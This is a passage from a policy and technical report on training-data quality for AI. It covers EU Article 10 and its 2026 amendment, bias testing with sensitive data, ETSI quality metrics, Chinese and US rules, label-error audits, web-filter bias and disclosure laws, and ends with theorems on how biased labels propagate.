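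For example, the company might score 500 résumés twice, once with common German first names and once with common Turkish ones. If the average score falls from 72 to 68, the company has found a bias without knowing which part of the pretraining data caused it. It could then hide names from the model and test again in case other details reveal applicants' ethnic background. This approach finds only the biases somebody thinks to test for. A company that could inspect the training data would have a better idea where to look.

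Under the Act, the company gets limited help from the model's developer. Developers of general-purpose models must give detailed technical documentation to regulators on request, and a shorter version to companies that build on the model. According to Punzi and colleagues, the shorter version contains only general information about how the model was developed and where its data came from. A voluntary EU code of practice provides a standard form but adds little for these companies. The companies are still legally responsible for showing that the finished system complies.

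Article 25(4) is meant to narrow this gap by requiring the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the builder needs. A small firm may have little power to negotiate with a leading AI developer. The July 2026 amendment strengthens the small firm's position somewhat, because the article now names suppliers of AI models and regulators can fine those who breach it. The duty applies to general-purpose models even if they have an open licence, but other freely available components with such a licence are exempt.

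If the company turns a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a hiring tool, the chatbot's provider normally has to disclose the chatbot's known limitations and allow access for testing. A large exception applies if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

Article 10 may therefore not require anyone to show that the pretraining text behind a hiring tool is sufficiently representative. The model's developer has no duty under the article unless it also provides a high-risk system, and the hiring tool's provider may have to meet the requirement only for test data. This is defensible if good tests catch the harmful effects of bad data, but it guarantees less than paragraph 3 suggests.

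### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It left paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 of Article 10 as they were but changed when they apply.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

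The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise providers. Europe's data protection authorities accepted that some of these reasons were at least partly objective, but worried about the delay's effect on people's rights while AI was changing so quickly.

A provision for existing systems may matter more than the delay. Article 10 will cover a system on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to the whole product line, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the data requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

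This rule gives providers a reason to delay improving old software built on poor data. They can avoid Article 10 by leaving the design alone, but a significant redesign would bring the full set of duties, even if it was meant to reduce bias. The exemption may not last long in practice, because hiring software goes out of date fairly quickly.

The European Union also narrowed which products count as high-risk. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The EU moved machinery to its own sector's rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to those rules by August 2028.

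### Using sensitive data to find bias

EU privacy law generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the hiring company can compare its error rates for men and women under the ordinary privacy rules, but it needs a special legal basis to compare them by ethnic origin.

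Until 2026 the EU AI Act gave that basis only to providers of high-risk systems. *Article 4a*, which the July amendment added, extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. It already applies, so that companies can look for bias before Article 10 requires them to. The article explicitly does not oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias.

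The permission comes with six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation sets technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It strictly controls access and documents who has it.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
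- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The processing must also be strictly necessary. Organisations that rely on the wider permission may look only for biases likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS raised the privacy objection to the Commission's draft. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle but warned that it could invite abuse. Almost any organisation that uses AI could cite bias as a reason to collect data on religion or health, and the collection itself puts people at risk. The draft also weakened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems, and to "necessary and proportionate" for the others.

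The lawmakers accepted much of this criticism. They restored strict necessity throughout and limited the kinds of bias that count. They also gave an example from outside the high-risk list, software that scores applications for public permits or licences. They did not expressly adopt the EDPB and EDPS's request to confine the wider permission to cases where the risk is "sufficiently serious".

Supporters of the permission reply that nobody can measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to which. Suppose hiring software is wrong about 10% of all applicants, and one applicant in ten belongs to an ethnic minority. The software may be wrong about 10% of each group, or about 8% of the majority and 28% of the minority, since 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% is also 10%. Nobody can tell these two cases apart from the overall figure alone. The EDPB and EDPS concede part of this point, acknowledging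 that failing to correct a bias may present a wider risk, both to the people whose data the system later processes and to society.

The reply is right about error gaps among real applicants, but it does not justify collecting everyone's ethnic origin. The test with German and Turkish names requires no sensitive data about real people. It can show whether the software reacts to names, but not whether it makes more mistakes about actual minority applicants. To measure this, the company needs group membership only for a test sample. A few hundred volunteers might be enough if they resemble the other applicants.

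Two of the conditions may make bias harder to measure. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving the data to an independent auditor, even though outside audits are often more credible than internal ones. And a company that deletes the data after correcting a bias will have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned. Both conditions protect people's privacy, so lawmakers could not simply drop them.

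### What the technical standards measure

Under EU law, a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Standards could therefore supply the detail that "sufficiently representative" lacks. Their late arrival was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one standard on dataset quality and governance and another on managing bias.

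In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical, non-binding recommendations in its *Data and data governance guideline*. iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* describes a European technical report that companies, public bodies and auditors can use to write data policies and choose quality measures. Neither the guideline nor the technical report has the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

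AESIA points to ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its five parts cover terms and concepts, quality measures, management requirements, the process for assuring quality, and governance. BSI's *Artificial intelligence data quality for analytics and machine learning*, the British edition of the part on measures, describes its contents as a data quality model, a set of measures and guidance on reporting results. It is for organisations that want to achieve "their data quality objectives", so an organisation can use it to measure and report how complete its data are but must set its own target for completeness.

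The most detailed public example of such measures is *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a report from the European standards body ETSI. It defines 18 metrics, most with a formula. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) sorts them into four groups: basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy. Completeness, for example, is the number of values present divided by the number expected, and label quality is the share of labels that agree with an expert's answer.

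### How ETSI's metrics worked on real datasets

ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets. One, published by NASA, has 20,631 rows of simulated sensor readings from 100 aircraft engines. It scored 100% for both completeness and accuracy. However, ETSI judged accuracy from 192 readings by one sensor in one engine, and counted a reading as correct if it was within three standard deviations of that sensor's own average. A sensor that always read one degree too high would have passed, because its average would also have been one degree too high.

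The other dataset comes from the 1994 US census and has 32,561 training records. Researchers have long used it to train software that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Metric | Census score | How ETSI calculated it | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Share of values present | People who are not in the dataset at all |
| Label quality | 100% | Checked the income label of 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 | The other 32,408 labels |
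| Coverage | 100% | All five racial categories appear | How many people each category has |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Women's rate of high income divided by men's | How many women the data include |
| Anonymity | 100% risk of identification | One person may be alone in a combination of age, race, sex and country | How many people are at such risk |

The figure for representation bias, which attracted the most attention, was 0.36. It is the share of women with high incomes, about 10.9%, divided by the share of men, about 30.6%. ETSI notes that people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible bias. But this metric compares how often women and men have high incomes, whereas representation bias usually means a shortage of examples. The dataset does have such a shortage, since only 10,771 of its records, or 33%, are of women. However, the ratio would be the same if women made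 up 1% of the records or 60%, as long as the same shares of women and men had high incomes.

The low ratio may also accurately reflect unequal pay and employment in 1994. If a developer changed women's recorded incomes until the ratio reached 0.8, the data would score better on this metric but be less accurate. A low score is a useful warning to examine the data more closely, but it isn't enough to determine the type of bias or the remedy.

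ETSI acknowledges some of these limits. It says that measuring the true accuracy of data about people usually requires an outside source, such as tax records to check reported incomes, and concludes that assessing data quality is "not a mechanical process" and depends on context. The group behind the report has nevertheless built an open-source tool that, according to Markovic, scores any dataset against all 18 metrics. Someone using such a tool could easily report a score of 100% without mentioning that it came from 153 easy cases.

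ETSI published the metrics as suggestions in a technical report and recommends turning them into a formal specification with standard test methods. Even then, a provider would have to argue that its scores are good enough for the system's purpose.

### China's limits on harmful content

China has set a kind of numerical limit that European law avoids, although for a different purpose. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to take effective measures to improve the quality of training data and make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. An earlier draft would have required providers to guarantee these qualities, but Chinese regulators, like European lawmakers, replaced the guarantee with a duty to make an effort.

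A technical document issued in February 2024 by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets the numerical limits. A provider must assess a source before collecting data from it, and must not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider must check again after collection. Reviewers must also read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, and at least 96% of those items must be free of the risks the document lists. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

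A sample of 4,000 is large enough to enforce a 5% limit on harmful content. If 4% of the training data is harmful, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.04 × 0.96/4,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so inspectors can tell a dataset with 4% harmful content from one with 6%. However, a source with a million pages could contain up to 50,000 harmful ones and still pass.

The definition of harmful content is more troubling. The listed risks include discrimination by ethnicity, religion and sex, which many principle documents also condemn. They also include content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, a description that a censor could apply to ordinary political criticism. A precise threshold makes the rule easier to enforce, but the share of harmful content doesn't necessarily indicate the quality of the data. A source could meet the 5% limit after losing every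 accurate account of a politically sensitive event, which would make its data less complete.

### The US order on truth-seeking and neutrality

The United States has no general federal law like Article 10, but it does set two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. They come from an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be nonpartisan, and its developers should not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

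The order concerns a model's answers and sets no standard for its training data. A developer could train on very biased text and still comply if later training produced truthful and neutral answers. The ban on encoding judgements covers only those encoded "intentionally", so a slant that a model picked up by accident from its training text does not clearly breach it, although it could still conflict with the wider requirement of neutrality.

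The White House budget office issued procurement guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance relies largely on documentation that agencies should obtain from vendors, including an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, and guidance for users. Users also need a way to report answers that break the principles. The order tells officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical details such as a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An agency can therefore learn something about how a vendor shaped its model, but probably cannot examine the training data itself.

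The American and European approaches could conflict over attempts to correct historical bias. Suppose a developer finds that its model nearly always describes engineers as men, and adds training examples about women engineers. In a high-risk hiring system, European regulators might regard this as a proper measure against bias. The US order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among objectionable practices, so an American agency might see the same change as an ideological judgement. A developer that sells in both markets could try to satisfy both sides by disclosing the change, because the order lets vendors disclose such judgements in their documentation. Showing that the model still answers factual questions correctly, such as what share of engineers are women, would also help.

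## What inspections of datasets and surveys of developers show

The EU AI Act requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". How demanding this is in practice depends on how flawed real datasets are and how hard they are to repair. The best figures are for label errors, because a person can check an image's label by looking at the image.

### Wrong labels in well-known datasets

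For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched for wrong labels in ten image, text and sound datasets that researchers commonly use to test AI systems. One was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "pier" and "computer mouse". For most of the datasets they checked only the test data, but training data are usually collected in a similar way, so the results are a rough guide to errors there too.

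Checking every item by hand would have cost too much, so an algorithm called confident learning selected items for people to check. It trains a model on the existing labels and flags items where the model's predictions clearly favour a different label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the datasets, and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. In ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or about 6%.

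These figures are minimums, because nobody checked the items the algorithm passed. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had a team of seven trained annotators check the same 50,000 photographs, and about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from several categories, so even a correct label could be incomplete. Another 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Some errors were hard to spot. The team changed one snake's label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

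Part of the increase from 6% to 12% may reflect different definitions. The annotators kept finding cases that their guidelines did not settle, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and Volkov and colleagues had to revise the guidelines midway. They conclude that nobody can realistically label a dataset of this size in one pass. Their own labels also have weaknesses, because all the annotators were European, they were not wildlife experts, and suggestions from AI models may have influenced them.

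Confident learning also misses errors because it learns from the labels it is checking. If the people who tagged a set of documents consistently filed invoices as letters, the model would learn to do the same and would not flag the mistake. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, whose labels came from tags that non-specialists had added to material indexed for litigation. Confident learning estimated that 2% to 6% of the test labels were wrong. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages, and the algorithm had caught less than a quarter of the wrong ones.

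This makes label bias hard to find automatically. If the supervisors at the hypothetical hiring company consistently underrated women, a model trained on their ratings would treat low ratings for women as normal. The algorithm would be better at finding accidental errors, such as a supervisor ticking the wrong box.

Label errors are especially common among the items that AI systems get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that defeated earlier models, have wrong labels. Good models disagree with wrong labels more often than with correct ones, which could explain much of this. Suppose 5% of 10,000 images are mislabeled, and a model agrees with 90% of the correct labels and none of the wrong ones. It will seem to fail on 950 correctly labeled images and 500 mislabeled ones, so about a third of its apparent failures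 are label errors. A developer with a small budget can therefore find many errors by checking a model's failures first, but this won't reveal consistent labeling mistakes that the model has learned to copy.

Correcting test labels can change how good a system appears. With the new ImageNet labels, measured accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for ordinary image classifiers, but by 5% to 6% for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. One likely reason is that the classifiers had trained on ImageNet's own labels and learned its conventions, including the mistaken ones.

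Fully repairing even a modest-sized dataset is slow. Seven annotators took about two years to review the labels of the scanned documents. AI models can now do more of this work, but their judgements also need checking. Automated judges' estimates of the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard fell between 37% and 58%, while the human labels implied 36%.

### Whose writing the filters remove

Nobody can check by hand all the text used to train a language model. A person who spent one minute on each of 365 million web pages would need about 3,000 working years. Developers therefore rely on software to filter out pages that look harmful or badly written.

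Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what such filters had done to a collection of that size, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). C4 came from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its makers removed, among other pages, very short ones and any that contained even one word from a list of "bad" words. The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

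Dodge and colleagues measured the list's effect by comparing C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the list. They estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets.

| Most likely dialect of the page | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
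| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The list removed many pages that its makers were not trying to exclude. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the words. Long pages were removed more often because they have more chances to contain a forbidden word, and a single one could remove a whole article on breast cancer.

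The dialect figures are uncertain because they come from a model trained on tweets, which may misjudge other kinds of writing. African American English makes up only 0.07% of the pages in C4, and would have made up about 0.11% without the word list. Most of the shortage therefore already existed in the web snapshot or came from other filters. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that newer open collections still often underrepresent and misrepresent African American language.

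Many developers now use classifiers to judge quality. They choose text they regard as good, such as Wikipedia, books or pages that Reddit users have linked to, and train a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page by how closely it resembles the chosen text, and developers drop pages with low scores or include fewer of them.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and English-language filters on 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. Software extracted the site owners' interests, occupations and locations from those pages. If a filter removes the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, a group that it treats neutrally should lose about 10% of its pages. A reconstruction of the quality filter for GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents' pages.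 When set to keep only the highest-scoring 10% of all pages, a filter based on Reddit links kept 43% of game developers' pages.

Home inspectors may write well, but their subject interests few Wikipedia and Reddit users. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality filters work partly as topic filters. They remove rubbish, but they also remove sound writing on subjects rarely covered in the texts they use as examples of quality, so an attempt to improve quality can make data less complete. A developer who looked only at the remaining pages would see cleaner text and might not notice what was missing.

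The English-language filters also favoured some regions over others. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with eastern Asia as pages associated with northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a first test for English. Some contained names of local people and products that the filter did not recognise as English, and others gave the same text in two languages. Asian pages still tended to score lowest after Lucy and colleagues allowed for differences in topic. Some results did not fit the expected bias towards the powerful. The filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather not have their writing used for training.

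Quality filters can also accept documents for their style rather than their content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and scored them with the filter used to build FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Reformatting alone changed the result from rejected to accepted for about 7% of the documents.

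Filters against harmful content miss much of it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to classify 3 million web pages. The model classified 4.1% of pages from Common Crawl as toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, a newer filtered collection. These figures suggest that C4's filters removed roughly half of the toxic pages, although the samples are not a strict before-and-after test. C4's word list alone removed 42% of the pages in African American English. By this measure of toxicity, even unfiltered Common Crawl would meet China's 5% limit on harmful content, although China's list of harms is different.

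### Language coverage in name only

A collection that nominally covers a hundred languages may contain very little usable text in many of them. mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, covers 101 languages, including Yiddish. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which presents a Yiddish language model, reports that an inspection of the Yiddish portion found noise, machine translations and text that was not Yiddish. Its developers decided to build their own collection instead.

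Mistakes like these begin with the software that identifies languages. According to *CommonLID* (2026), many of the most popular tools recognise no more than about 200 languages. Tools that recognise many more were trained mostly on religious texts for the rarer ones, because the Bible has been translated into over 1,000 languages and few other texts have. One such tool tends to select religious pages when it sorts web text. Filtering with it can therefore also reduce coverage, since a developer collecting text in a rare language may get many sermons but hardly any recipes or news.

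Data for making AI systems safe has the same weakness. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes an audit of 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. Claims about how well a multilingual dataset covered its languages often failed when the auditors checked each language separately, and the gaps were generally worse for languages with fewer resources. Overall figures can hide problems in a small group, so a dataset can have a high overall rate of checking by native speakers even if no native speaker has read the Hausa part.

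### What developers report about their own data

Researchers could inspect these datasets because anyone can download them. Most companies keep their data private, so evidence about private datasets comes mainly from asking the people who work with them.

Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed people in the EU who help build machine-learning products. In November 2024 they sent the questionnaire to contacts in more than 50 organisations, asked them to pass it on, and posted it in online communities. Of the 250 people who started, 185 from 24 countries gave complete answers. Wang and colleagues asked respondents what they did about data quality, why, and which problems remained. To encourage candour, they did not ask respondents whether they complied with the law.

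About 66% of respondents filled in missing values, and 50% checked that data were accurate. Missing critical values were a problem for 43%, a lack of documentation for 41%, incorrect values for 33% and biased data for 30%. Filling in a missing value often means inserting an estimate. This makes a dataset more complete but not more accurate, so a table filled entirely with estimates would score 100% on ETSI's completeness metric.

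The most common reason for dealing with data problems, given by 68%, was their effect on the model's performance. That gives developers a good reason to fix flaws that lower overall accuracy, but less reason to fix flaws that harm a small group, because these barely affect the overall score.

Teams that worked to represent groups fairly were also more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match). Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that this work is useless, since teams probably take it up where they have already noticed bias. The 30% who reported biased data are also not a good estimate of how many teams have it, because teams can report only the bias they have noticed, and a team that has never compared men with women, for example, will have none to report.

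The sample also limits how far the percentages can be generalised. Wang and colleagues give a range of 24% to 37% for the figure on bias, allowing for sampling error, but the formula assumes a random sample, and these respondents volunteered or heard about the survey from a colleague. Nearly 30% worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. People who choose to answer a questionnaire about data quality probably care more about the subject than most, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

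A smaller study, *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of why the problems persist. The researchers interviewed 14 people working in the EU for about an hour each between April and December 2025. Ten had technical or data roles, and four worked on legal compliance at audit firms. The researchers asked them about real cases and invented ones, such as a dataset of uncertain origin that might improve a model.

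Participants described data that many people had handled. One, at a bank, joked that anyone retracing a dataset's history would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools". Another said that fixing a model's poor results for some groups became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision", because the business wanted to use the model. Fairness checks mostly relied on improvised scripts. At one company, the technical staff and the lawyers each believed that the other was reviewing the procedures.

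The researchers found only fourteen participants, through contacts and at industry events, so their study cannot establish how common these problems are. The participants' accounts do show how a company can end up with poor data even though its staff know the rules and want to follow them. Neither study examined any company's data, so the share of European companies that could meet Article 10 today remains unknown.

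### Datasheets for datasets

The usual remedy for poor documentation is a datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It accompanies a dataset and explains what the data contain, how people collected them and what they are suitable for. The hiring company's datasheet might state that supervisors supplied the ratings, that only 50 of the files are women's, and that rejected applicants have no ratings. A colleague who wanted to use the data for a branch abroad would have some warning.

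Wang, Groth and colleagues report that teams usually write datasheets afterwards, separately from the software that processes the data, and that the datasheets soon go out of date. One participant spent weeks each year turning a technical process into a 200-page compliance report. A datasheet written after training can still help the next user, but it comes too late to change what the team collected. Wang, Irion and colleagues suggest that software should record each step automatically as it processes the data. This would keep the record current, though it is easier to log automatically that someone deleted 4,000 rows than to record why.

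Datasheets also suit a hiring file better than a web archive, because nobody knows who wrote most of the text in the archive. For web text, Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting which websites the pages came from, what the text contains, and what the filters excluded. A datasheet that described only the finished C4 dataset could have been entirely accurate without revealing that the word list had removed 42% of the pages in one dialect.

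### Disclosure laws in California and the EU

Since January 2026, the California law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve categories, including where the data came from, whether they include personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary", and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025.

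In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such summaries cannot achieve some of the aims people have for them. They match each aim with the minimum information needed to achieve it.

| What the developer provides | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|
| A description of the data and their sources | Whether the developer reports using varied sources and cleaning the data |
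| Answers about whether a given document is in the data | Whether a particular person's work is in the data |
| A sufficiently large random sample, or the full dataset | Whether the data represent a population |

Current disclosure laws require little more than the description in the first row. A developer could report training on "publicly available web pages" whether 0.07% or 7% of its text was in African American English. The sample has to be random, because a developer who picked the examples could choose flattering ones. It also has to be large, because if the true share were 0.07%, a random sample of 10,000 pages would contain only about seven in that dialect, too few for a reliable estimate. A sample of a million would contain about 700.

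Even someone with full access to the finished dataset could not see what the filters removed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's word list only because they also had a version of the dataset made without it.

Shen and colleagues accept that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair system. For instance, a developer can give extra weight to examples from a small group to offset some of the imbalance. A regulator who cares mainly about how a model behaves might therefore do better to test it, though sampling the data can help the regulator decide what to test for.

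Enforcement is also weak, especially in California. AB 2013 makes no agency responsible for checking the summaries, and penalties under the state's general unfair competition law reach only $2,500 per violation. In the EU, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Shen and colleagues compare the California law with American food labels, which people often cite as a model for AI. When regulators tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of the products had incorrect vitamin A and C content on their labels, and the regulators later stopped this testing.

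The first summaries under AB 2013 varied in detail. OpenAI published a short general description, and Google published a brief statement that covers all its generative AI services. Anthropic provided the most detail and tried to address every category. Shen and colleagues judge that none is specific enough to change how companies use data.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detailed lists of a dataset's contents would not help much, because they do not explain why anyone chose those contents. The largest AI companies run their own crawlers, programs that collect web pages, and outsiders do not know what determines which pages these fetch first. Earlier research on crawlers suggests that the order can favour older, well-linked English pages from institutions. Orr adds that documentation tends to make a messy series of choices look orderly,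 so readers cannot see where somebody might have objected.

C4 illustrates Orr's point. Its makers could truthfully have reported that they used a list of offensive words to remove pages. An outsider would have learned more if told that the list came from a search engine's suggestion tool, because they might then have asked whether it suited medical articles. But a company can also make its reasons look better afterwards, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Dodge and colleagues discovered what the list did by examining data, without needing to know why it was chosen. Access to samples therefore seems more useful than an account of motives for finding out whether data are representative, though the account would help people debate whether the choices were justified.

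### The developers' case for secrecy

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013. It argued that the law destroys trade secrets by giving competitors a "roadmap" to the company's methods, and that it violates the US Constitution by forcing the company to speak. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Before the law passed, industry groups objected to an early version that required "a description" of the data, and the requirement was weakened to "a high-level summary".

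The trade-secret argument has some merit. Companies spend heavily on finding out which data improve a model, and some pay for exclusive access to data. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, anyone could download it, but outsiders learned little about which data had made it so good at mathematics. A rival that knew could have skipped many expensive experiments.

Developers also have legal reasons to say little about their training data. A company that admits to training on copyrighted books makes it easier for their authors to sue, and a $2,500 penalty for a vague summary may look cheap compared with a lawsuit. Privacy is a better justification for withholding data than legal risk, because web text contains a lot of personal information, and publishing a complete training set would expose it to anyone who searched.

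xAI also argued in its lawsuit that the law does not make clear how the summaries would help consumers. Shen and colleagues partly agree, finding the required information inadequate for several of its stated purposes. They conclude that policymakers should either require more information or support research into ways of verifying claims about data without revealing the data.

The arguments for secrecy are much stronger against publishing training data than against inspecting it confidentially. One US court has allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data for unauthorised use of their work. An auditor could check representativeness in a similar way, working on the developer's premises with a random sample of the data and a sample of what the filters removed, and publishing only the percentages. Competitors would learn very little from being told that 0.07% of a company's text is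 in African American English. Finding people to do the work may be harder, because government agencies employ few AI experts.

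## What theory predicts about learning from flawed data

Counting the wrong labels and missing groups in a dataset isn't enough to show how a system trained on it will behave. The usual prediction is "bias in, bias out". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) illustrates it with a medical school that trained an admissions program on its staff's past decisions. The staff had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program was too.

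The saying holds in that case, but not in general. Mathematical models of learning show that a system can also amplify a bias, average it out or reverse it, depending on how the bias entered the data. These results are proven, so they hold wherever their assumptions do, but those assumptions are often strict.

### How biased searches can reverse a bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) tests the saying in its title with a model of police searches. The model has selective labels, meaning that the data show whether a person carried contraband only if the police searched that person. The police are biased and search members of one group on weaker grounds than members of the other. They also see things that the data omit, such as how nervous a person looks.

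Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each. In each group, 50 people look suspicious and 50 look calm. Contraband carriers make up 40% of the suspicious-looking people and 10% of the calm-looking people, or 25% of the group. The police search only the suspicious-looking people in A but everyone in B, and nobody records who looked suspicious. A system trained on these records will learn different things depending on what its developer asks it to predict.

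| What the system predicts | People in the training data | Group A | Group B | Effect on the police's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person carries contraband | Those searched | 40% | 25% | Reverses it |
| Whether the police search a person | Everyone | 50% | 100% | Inherits it |
| Whether the police find contraband, counting the unsearched as innocent | Everyone | 20% | 25% | Inherits it |

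The system trained on search results estimates the risk correctly for B because the police searched everyone there. It overestimates the risk for A because the data leave out the calm half of A. If the police then searched everyone whose predicted risk was at least 30%, they would search all of A and none of B.

Rambachan and Roth prove that this is not a quirk of the numbers. Let Y be 1 if a person carries contraband, S be 1 if the police search that person, and R be 1 for members of group B. X stands for the recorded details and U for what only the police see. The police search anyone for whom

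E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

The left side is the person's risk, given everything the police know. The number c is the risk at which a search seems worthwhile, and τ measures the bias as the amount by which that threshold is lower for group B. In the example, c could be 30% and τ 20 percentage points, so the threshold for B would be 10%, low enough to include the calm people.

For a system trained on search results, E[Y | X = x, R = 1, S = 1] never rises as τ rises, whatever the recorded details x (Theorem 1). This means that the more biased the police are against group B, the lower (or at least no higher) the risk the system predicts for B, while its predictions for A stay the same. This happens because when the police set a lower bar for searching people in B, the people they add are less risky than everyone they were already searching, which lowers the average.

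Theorem 2 states that, for a system trained to predict the searches themselves, E[S | X = x, R = 1], the expected search rate among people with X = x and R = 1, never falls as τ rises, because a higher τ lowers the bar for a search and so can only add searches. A third theorem gives the same result for a system that counts unsearched people as innocent.

The argument also holds when bias reduces the number of labels. Suppose that 80% of applicants who interview well would do good work, compared with 40% of those who interview badly, and that half of the men and half of the women interview well. A biased company hires men regardless of how they interview, but hires only the women who interview well. If the company doesn't record how applicants interviewed, software trained on its employees' performance will predict that 60% of male applicants and 80% of female applicants would do good work,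 though the true figure is 60% for both. Software trained to predict whom the company hired would favour men. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly use past hiring decisions as the label.

### What the reversal depends on

The theorems compare more biased decision-makers with less biased ones, and do not show that any of the resulting systems is fair. They also assume the outcome is recorded honestly. If officers planted evidence on members of B or ignored contraband carried by members of A, the data would have label bias, and Theorem 1 would no longer apply.

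The result also assumes that bias means applying a different standard to each group. Under fairly mild conditions, it still holds if officers make random mistakes in judgement, but Rambachan and Roth say that stereotypes, or judgements that are less reliable for one group, might produce a different result. The proofs apply to the best possible predictor and don't account for errors caused by limited data.

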